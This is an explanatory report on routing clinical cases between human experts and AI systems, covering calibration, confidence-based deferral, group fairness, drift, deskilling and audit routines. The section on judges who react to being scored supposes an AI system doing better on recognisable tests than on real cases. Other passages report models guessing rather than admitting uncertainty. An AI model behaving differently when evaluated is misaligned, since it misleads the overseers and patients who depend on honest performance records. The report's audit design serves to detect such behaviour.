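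In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05. With independent seeds, the share was between 3% and 6%, as it should be. With the strongest dependence simulated, it was 14% with 10 seeds, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100. Adding seeds made the problem worse because those 100 seeds carried only about as much information as 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, the effective number of independent seeds cannot exceed about 15, however many the analyst adds.

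The 68% figure is an extreme case, since few panels answer 100 seed questions. But in three published studies, 18 to 21 seed questions were only as informative as about 11 to 13 independent ones. Under other reasonable assumptions, that estimate ranged from 8 to 15, because a single set of outcomes can't fully separate a shared surprise from a bias that all the experts have.

The simplest correction is to divide the test statistic T by the ratio of actual to effective seeds. The best expert in a study of oil and economic growth had a T of 11.2 on 20 seeds, for a score of 0.01. Dividing by the estimated ratio of 1.83 raises the score to about 0.1, which is no longer low enough to reject that expert at the usual 5% level. The correction didn't improve the weights in Calleo's simulations, where pools with corrected weights did about as well on new questions as pools with the usual weights, or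 slightly worse. The usual score is too low for everyone, but it is still lowest for the experts who really are badly calibrated. The correction is worth making when someone has to decide whether an expert meets a standard.

A clinic's test photographs can also share a cause. Suppose it has 100 photographs, five from each of 20 patients, and a judge's results on two photographs of the same patient have a correlation of 0.25. The standard formula for clustered samples gives 100/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 50, so the photographs are equivalent to 50 independent ones. When the clinic sets some cases aside for testing, it should keep each patient's photographs together, as Calleo recommends for related seeds. Otherwise the router can do well in the test because it has already learned about the same patients.

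### Why an AI system can be most confident where it is wrong

A classifier with only two possible answers has to divide 100% probability between them, even for a picture unlike anything in its training data. If it has learned to recognise melanomas by their dark pigment, it may classify a pale one as a very clear example of a harmless mole. It can then be more confident in that mistake than in its correct classification of a dark melanoma.

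Language models can also guess instead of admitting they don't know. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) attributes this to right-or-wrong scoring, under which a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper adds that models make up more answers about rare conditions, for which they have seen little training data.

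Models' stated confidence also responds too little to difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. On easy tests, most were underconfident. To vary the difficulty precisely, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death, given sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability 9.6%. The researchers suggest an explanation that also applies to people. If a harder task lowers accuracy by 30 points but confidence by only 10, overconfidence grows by 20 points, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

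Newer models still overestimate what they can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. Those nine new theorems and counterexamples are remarkable, but the estimates had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The winner's curse probably contributed, since the model picked the problems on which its estimates were highest.

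The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures on which it gave itself at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A team with time for only 17 attempts would do well to choose those 17. But a router that compared the model's 62% estimate with a mathematician's realistic 20% would give every conjecture to the model, even though its true chance of success was half the mathematician's.

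On medical questions, the reliability of a stated probability depends heavily on the model. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) looked at answers with a stated probability of at least 90%. Among these, the model JEV gave an average probability of 98.2% and was right 98.3% of the time, while Solar Decide gave an average of 97.9% and was right 89.2% of the time. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 90% to most of its answers, so a lower one already suggested that the answer might be wrong. It was right on only 41.1% of the answers to which it gave between 80% and 90%.

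A confidence cut-off that works on one set of questions may fail on another. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested one model on several sets of questions and counted errors among answers with at least 90% confidence. The error rate was 3.9% on a set about biological weapons risks and 38.1% on questions about scientific papers, though the second figure comes from only 21 answers.

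Sometimes a model's stated confidence doesn't usefully rank its answers. MedGemma, a medical model that reads images, gave the same confidence to 96% of the tissue samples in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026). Telling it to be less confident about ambiguous samples changed its average confidence by 0.0007. Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they have the same score, so a clinic with such a model needs another signal, such as agreement among repeated answers to the same case. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge an author's age from writing. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to being right or was higher for wrong answers.

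### When abstaining by confidence helps

Many routers keep the AI system's confident answers and send the rest to a human. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition under which raising the confidence cut-off never lowers accuracy on the answers kept. For any two cut-offs, the answers between them must be right no more often than the answers above the higher one.

Suppose an AI system is right on 60% of its low-confidence answers, 85% of its medium-confidence ones and 75% of its high-confidence ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 73%. Dropping the low group raises this to 80%, but dropping the medium group as well lowers it to 75%. Anyone with graded answers can sort them by confidence and check whether accuracy falls as confidence rises. For routing to work, the human must also do better than the AI system on the cases passed to them.

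Doku found that when a model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, its accuracy rose with each of five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. The model was right on 86% of stays with confidence above 0.6, but these were only 8% of the total, so people would still have had to handle nearly all the work.

How well a confidence measure identifies poor predictions depends on why the system is uncertain. In predicting film ratings, Doku measured confidence by the number of earlier ratings. When the test users were new, dropping the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the test ratings came from a later period, dropping the least certain predictions reduced the error at first but eventually raised it from 1.027 to 1.035. A count of past ratings can reveal missing data but not a change in tastes.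 Disagreement among five versions of the model was a better measure for the later ratings, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small reversal along the way.

Selecting cases by confidence also doesn't make any more of a system's answers right, so it can raise accuracy only up to a limit. If a system is right on a share p of all cases and keeps a share c, its accuracy on the kept cases is at most p/c (or 100% if that is lower). *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard limit to rare-disease diagnosis. Eight small language models named the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. Even if the best of them could perfectly recognise its own right answers, keeping 10% of cases would give at most 46% accuracy. Larger models reached 15.8–22.4%, so the limit no longer ruled out good results for them. A clinic can calculate p/c before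 it starts working on confidence measures.

Jiang and colleagues also distinguish whether the top answer is right from whether any available answer is right, two questions that a single confidence score tends to conflate. For Exomiser, a program that compares a patient's symptoms with known profiles, the score gap between the first and second candidates was the best signal of whether the top answer was right. Keeping only the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the largest gap raised accuracy from 13.3% to 29.0%, while selecting cases by the top score alone didn't help. But the gap doesn't measure how well the candidates fit overall, and in a separate test on scientific papers, it was the worst of three signals for detecting that the right paper was missing from the collection. A router that has to detect unfamiliar cases therefore shouldn't rely on the gap alone. The researchers also prove that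 it's impossible to tell from scores alone which of the two signals will work better, so the clinic needs some cases with known answers.

### Estimates that are wrong for one group of people

Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin. Its classifier is right on 92% of the first group and 70% of the second, and its dermatologist is right on 85% of both. The classifier is right on 89.8% of patients overall, so a router that uses only averages sends it every case. The classifier then gets 898 right, only 15 fewer than if the router had sent the patients with dark skin to the dermatologist. But all 15 extra errors fall on those patients, doubling their wrong diagnoses from 15 to 30.

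Splitting the estimates by group helps only if the test contains enough people from each. In a random sample of 200 patients, about 20 would have dark skin. If the judges' errors are independent, this sample has a 12% chance of ranking the classifier higher for that group, even though it is 15 points worse. The chance of a wrong ranking for patients with light skin is only 2%. Testing 100 patients from each group instead would reduce the risk to less than 1% for patients with dark skin and raise it to 6% for those with light skin. Equal groups are better here because a wrong choice loses only 7 points for patients with light skin, compared with 15 for those with dark skin.

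Passing uncertain cases to a human can make unfairness worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so abstaining can widen the differences in accuracy between groups. The result also depends on who receives the cases. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases, even if it is unsure about them. If the answers used to measure competence come from biased decisions, the competence estimates will not reveal the bias.

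Equal deferral rates are a poor test of fairness. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predicted pupils' answers to mathematics questions abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender group. The rate rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, which the paper attributes to harder questions. Neither pattern shows whether the final decisions were equally good across groups. Judging that requires comparing the whole system's errors, including the human's, in each group.

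One defence is to set a maximum error rate for each group. The AI system then has to pass more cases to humans from any group on which it is less accurate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that such a group may get less service. In a clinic, patients in that group would wait longer for a doctor while others got an immediate answer. The clinic should therefore track waiting times by group as well as error rates.

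### Shrinking the estimates and requiring a clear gap

An analyst who combines two judges' forecasts can move the weights part of the way back towards equality. Suppose an AI system's record suggests giving it 90% of the weight, and the analyst uses 70%. In the formula for combining forecasts, the loss from a wrong weight is A times the square of the error in the weight, where A is the average squared disagreement between the forecasts. If 90% was right, moving to 70% adds 0.04A to the loss. If 50% was right, the move reduces the loss from 0.16A to 0.04A. With only these two possibilities, moving to 70% reduces the expected loss if the chance that the judges deserve equal weight is above 25%.

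Shrinking each group's estimate towards the judge's overall record, as with the dermatologist's pale moles, makes a router less likely to mistake a judge for a specialist, but it also hides real specialists, especially when groups are small. With the constant of 50 that Tiwari and colleagues used, the classifier's 70% on 20 patients with dark skin would become 84%, and nearly all of the dermatologist's 15-point advantage would disappear. Collecting more test cases from that group is a much better remedy than shrinkage.

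Another defence is to name a *default judge* and give a case to the other judge only if the estimated gap is clearly larger than its standard error. For the earlier example of two judges who differ by 10 points, the table shows the average loss of accuracy from choosing the wrong one after 50 test cases.

| Rule | Default is the worse judge | Default is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use whichever judge scored higher | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
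| Leave the default if the gap exceeds one standard error | 2.7 points | 0.04 points |
| Leave the default if the gap exceeds two standard errors | 6.5 points | Less than 0.01 points |

The strictest rule keeps a worse default 65% of the time, even though it looks scientific. If the clinic has no other reason to prefer either judge, it should use the one with the higher score. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) cites a proof of this for medical treatments. If each treatment has been tested the same number of times and each test either succeeds or fails, choosing the treatment with the most successes minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

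Waiting for a clear gap before departing from the default judge makes sense when other evidence supports the default. A judge who is ahead over 200 cases in 20 subjects is a good default in each subject, and ten cases in one subject shouldn't easily change that. Requiring a gap of one standard error seems a reasonable compromise in that situation. Using fewer groups also helps, because each group is another chance to mistake luck for specialist skill.

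The router's own software should compare the options' estimated quality and cost, rather than a language model following written instructions. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) gave four AI models the estimated quality of a fast and a slow option, the extra cost of the slow one, and a rule for choosing between them. It then changed only the weight given to cost, which changed the right choice. None of the models chose correctly in both versions, and two always chose the fast option.

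### Flagging unfamiliar cases

A clinic can also check whether a new case resembles the ones behind its estimates. A simple check is to note whether the photograph came from a new camera or the patient belongs to an age group missing from the test. The clinic can also look for disagreement among several models, or use a separate model to predict errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes earlier work in which such an error predictor improved when its training included some examples from outside the original subject. A clinic could therefore include a few unusual photographs when it trains its error predictor.

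A check for unfamiliar cases also raises false alarms. Suppose 10 cases in 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the check catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary cases. It will flag about 58 cases, of which only 8 are unfamiliar. Having a doctor look at all 58 may be worth the effort to avoid missing a melanoma, but that much review would be excessive for catching mislabelled product photographs.

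If a whole batch of cases is unfamiliar, it is better to turn off case-by-case routing. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) tested routers, which choose among language models, on data unlike the routers' training data. When cost didn't matter, none of the routers beat always using the single best model.

### Which judge should be the default

When neither estimate can be trusted, the clinic can still compare how much accuracy each choice could lose relative to the other. Suppose that on photographs from a new camera, the dermatologist's accuracy could be from 75% to 85% and the classifier's from 60% to 95%. Choosing the dermatologist could lose up to 20 percentage points (95 − 75), and choosing the classifier could lose up to 25 (85 − 60), so the dermatologist is the safer default by this measure. If her accuracy could be as low as 60%, choosing her could lose up to 35 points,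 and the classifier would be safer.

When a case is unfamiliar only to the AI system, defaulting to a human is usually right. A dermatologist can notice that a photograph looks strange, examine the patient or ask a colleague, and she may know things about the patient that aren't in the router's data. A classifier that misreads images from a new camera could make the same mistake on all of them before anybody notices. But the dermatologist needs time and means to use her advantages, so a tired doctor who gets the same photograph and 30 seconds to judge it isn't necessarily a safe default.

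The AI system may be the better default for cases that are hard for everyone. On the very hard cases among those Microsoft simulated, the AI system was right far more often than the physicians. Sending doubtful cases of that kind to a physician out of caution would probably have led to more wrong diagnoses. The default should therefore be whichever of the two, human or AI, has the better record on the most similar cases available, even if those are few or only roughly similar.

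The clinic may not have to rely on the doctor or the AI alone. It can ask both and call a second doctor if they disagree, or it can choose an action that does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, such as a biopsy or another photograph in a few weeks. These options take more time per case, so they suit the small share of cases where the estimates are weakest and a mistake would be serious.

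## When competence changes after the router is in use

A router that works well at launch can assign cases badly a year later, even if nobody changes it. In the thousand-case example, suppose a new camera lowers the AI system's accuracy on type A from 95% to 80%. The router still sends all 600 type A cases to the AI, so the total falls from 910 right answers to 820, which is 30 fewer than the human would get alone.

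Such change over time is usually called *drift*. It can affect the mix of cases as well as the judges' competence. If type A shrinks from 60% to 40% of all cases, the AI system's overall accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, even though its accuracy on each type hasn't changed. The router's rule is still right, but someone who looked only at the overall figure might change it unnecessarily. Leitão and colleagues point out that in fraud detection the cases can also change in response to the system, because fraudsters switch to methods it doesn't catch.

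### Tired experts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. For every 1,000 healthy women, that means about 110 more false alarms. An AI system with a specificity of 77% would be worse than the radiologists at the start of the morning and better by the end. (Specificity alone doesn't settle who should read, since radiologists who recall more women may also find more cancers.)

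The paper proposes a router that uses the expert's recent record as well as the current case, whereas an ordinary deferral network uses only the case. A recurrent network keeps a summary of earlier cases and updates it with each new case and with whether the expert's last known answer was right. The router computes the score for deferring from this summary. After launch, only deferred cases show whether the expert was right, so the router reuses the latest result until the next deferral.

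The researchers compared it with an ordinary router on three tasks. The X-ray figures give the chance that a random image with a condition scores higher than one without it.

| Task | Ordinary router | Router with the expert's record |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, three experts | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general and emergency | 0.792, 0.774 | 0.836, 0.806 |
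| Hate speech, three patterns of drift | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

All these experts were simulated. For the photographs, their accuracy followed that of three real people who had each labelled 200 images. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. When the researchers replayed the three people's real answers, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the smallest could be due to chance. But such people are rare, with only 18 of the 2,571 in the dataset losing more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session.

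The X-ray result is even weaker evidence about ordinary practice. The researchers took the pattern of a working week from a study of tired radiology residents. Tracking an expert helps only if the expert goes from being better than the AI system to being worse, or back again. At a realistic size, the drift was too small to change who should decide, so the researchers made it several times larger.

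Most of the gain came from what the router had learned in training about the usual timing of the drift. Removing all feedback after launch lowered its accuracy on the photographs by at most 0.36 points. For the expert with the sharp decline, prompt feedback added 0.36 points, but feedback that arrived only every ten images added 0.15. Feedback mattered more when the change was unexpected, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points during a sudden 15-point drop in accuracy that lasted five images.

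In a skin clinic, biopsy results take days, so the router can't use them to detect that a doctor is tired this afternoon. The time of day and the hours since her last break are available immediately and would probably be more useful inputs. The paper also warns that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommends using them only for routing.

### Skill loss after exposure to AI

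A router can also change the competence of the people who work with it. If it sends routine cases to the AI system, a dermatologist sees mostly difficult ones, gets less practice on routine cases and may judge those less well when the system fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5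 points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

With the software on, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only AI-on and AI-off days would have suggested that the software raised the rate by about 3 points, although both rates were below the original 28.4% (the AI-on rate not significantly so). A clinic could make the same mistake by measuring its "human alone" baseline after its doctors have got used to a router, so it should measure that baseline before launch.

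The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly reflect unusually good results in the first period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

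In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, which isn't necessarily harmful. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the software off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

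A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
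| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The trial could have missed a small loss, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence as inconsistent, but both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using the software.

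Neither study tested routing. A doctor who decides deferred cases alone has no on-screen marks to rely on, but she does lose practice on the cases she never sees. The evidence justifies monitoring doctors' skills and giving them some routine cases, but not avoiding routers.

### Estimates that stop receiving evidence

A router learns about a human only from the cases it sends to that human. Suppose a new dermatologist is right on 65% of pale moles in her first few months, while the AI system is right on 70%. The router stops sending them to her. A year later she might be right on 85%, but nobody will find out, because she no longer gets any. If the router's estimate of her accuracy had been too high instead, she would have kept getting pale moles, and her mistakes would have lowered it.

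The danger with the AI system is overestimating its competence, at least where only an expert review reveals whether its answer was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* simulated a router that used the unadjusted average from the reviewed answers as its estimate. In 100 runs of 100,000 mathematics questions each, the avoidable loss ranged from the equivalent of 11 wrong answers to 10,658. Runs with fewer reviews generally did worse, because lucky early answers had cut the reviews short.

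The paper's own, more cautious algorithm avoids this, but it assumes that the AI system's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once good results lift the estimate for a level above the cut-off, reviews at that level stop, and a later fall in accuracy could go unnoticed. Retraining the router on its own records doesn't solve the problem either. As Leitão and colleagues explain, the human answers in those records cover only the cases that the old router deferred.

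### A random audit of 200 cases a month

The remedy is to send some cases to both judges at random. Suppose a group of clinics handles 10,000 cases a month and audits 200 of them. If the AI system is right on 95% of cases, the standard error of its score in the audit is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 1.54 percentage points

A fall to 90% is therefore about three standard errors. Suppose the clinics set off an alarm whenever the AI system gets at least 17 of the 200 wrong. If its accuracy is still 95%, a false alarm will occur in about 2% of months. If its accuracy has fallen to 90%, the chance of an alarm is about 79% in the first month and about 96% within two months.

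The audit takes little extra work. If the router normally defers a quarter of all cases, a human would have answered about 50 of the 200 anyway, so the audit adds 150 human answers to the usual 2,500. It also gives doctors some routine cases to practise on.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. A fall from 95% to 93% is 1.3 standard errors in one month's audit, but 3.2 in six months' audits combined. Rare types of case need their own sample. If 5% of the photographs show pale moles, a monthly audit will include only about ten, too few to reliably detect even a 20-point fall in accuracy. The clinics could instead audit 50 of the 500 pale moles and 150 of the 9,500 other cases, then weight each group's accuracy by its share of all cases to get the overall accuracy.

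The audit also needs the right answers, from biopsies, follow-up or an independent panel. If the clinics know only how often the two judges agree, a drop in agreement shows that something has changed, but not which judge got worse.

The route doesn't always need to change after an alarm, because the AI system should keep any type of case on which it still performs better than the human.

### When the AI system changes

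When an AI system is updated, the old version's record no longer applies. An update that makes the system more accurate overall can still make the router less accurate. In the thousand-case example, suppose an update raises the AI system's accuracy on type B from 70% to 88% but lowers it on type A from 95% to 92%. Alone, the new version gets 904 cases right, up from 850. But if the router keeps sending type B to the human, its total falls from 910 to 892. Sending every case to the AI system gets 904 right and needs no human answers, but that is still fewer than the 910 the router got right before the update.

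The clinics can easily test a new version on cases from past audits. After six months, they have 1,200 randomly chosen cases with a human answer and, for most, a known outcome. They can run the new version on all of these in a day and compare its answers with the human ones before switching. This works only if the developer hasn't trained the new version on the same cases, which is a real risk if the clinics share their images.

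A provider may also change a model without changing its name. To catch this, the clinics can run a fixed set of cases every week and check whether the answers vary more than they normally do between runs.

### Judges who react to being scored

An audit measures everyday performance only if the judge treats audited cases like any others. A doctor who sees "audit" on a file may spend ten minutes on it instead of two. An AI system may also behave differently if a feature of the input, such as an unusually tidy description, distinguishes tests from real cases. Suppose the system is right on 95% of recognisable tests but only 85% of ordinary cases, while the human is right on 90% of both. A router that used the test scores would send every case to the AI system, and accuracy on ordinary cases would be 5 percentage points lower than if the human had decided them.

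For the AI system, the simplest protection is to choose the audit cases after it has answered. Humans should receive audited cases in the normal queue and format, at normal times of day. Staff should know that audits take place and how the clinics use the results, but not which cases are audited.

Rewards can distort answers too. The Brier score makes honesty the best strategy only if a stated probability has no other consequences for the person who states it. Suppose a router shows a doctor a summary of each case and gives her the case if she states at least 80% confidence. The clinic pays her €50 per case, minus €100 times her Brier score. If she honestly reports a 70% chance of being right, she gets no case and no money. If she says 80%, her expected Brier score is 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.22, so she would earn €28 on average.

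Paying the doctor for her time rather than per case removes this reason to exaggerate. But a salaried doctor may be tempted to understate her competence if a good record only brings her more of the difficult cases. The clinic should count those cases as more work when it sets her workload.

A score can also be a poor measure of what matters. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) warns that AI help may raise adenoma detection rates mainly by finding tiny growths, which would make the rate easier to game and less useful as a guide to cancer prevention. In a three-year Japanese study that the letter discusses, doctors maintained their detection rate without AI, and examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths, though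 an observational study can't establish that.

### A maintenance routine

For each case, the clinics should log the date and time, the case type, the AI system's version and settings, both competence estimates, every answer and, once known, the outcome. They should also record whether the case was chosen for a random audit and how likely that was, since the weighting depends on this probability. Staff need a way to report AI errors that fall outside the audit. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes such reports as vital for safety but warns against adding much to doctors' work.

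The competence estimates should rely mainly on recent cases. If accuracy is 95% for a year and then 90% for a month, the average over all 13 months is 94.6%, which barely shows the fall. The average over the last three months is 93.3%. An average over a shorter period responds faster but is noisier, so rare types of case may need a longer period.

There is no standard schedule, but this would be a reasonable start for the 10,000 cases a month.

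| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every month | Score both judges on the audit, separately for each main type of case |
| Every three months | Update the competence estimates and check that the router still beats each judge alone |
| An audit sets off the alarm | Audit another 200 cases at once, and if the alarm repeats, return the affected types to the default judge |
| The AI model, its settings or the camera changes | Use the default judge until the new arrangement has passed a test on suitable cases |
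| The share of deferred cases changes sharply | Look for a change in the images or the mix of patients before moving any threshold |
| Outcomes or logs are missing for a month | Treat the estimates as out of date and use the default judge for high-risk cases |

If the alarm went off because the default judge got worse, the cases should go to the other judge, provided that recent audits show the other judge does better.

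Returning to a human default also requires enough people. If doctors normally decide 2,500 of the 10,000 cases, sending them everything would quadruple their work, and many of the extra cases would be kinds they now rarely see. This could happen without warning. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack could make the AI system unavailable. The clinics should decide in advance which patients doctors would see first and which could safely wait. They could rehearse the switch for a day once or twice a year, which would also give doctors some of the practice without AI that van de Sande and colleagues recommend.
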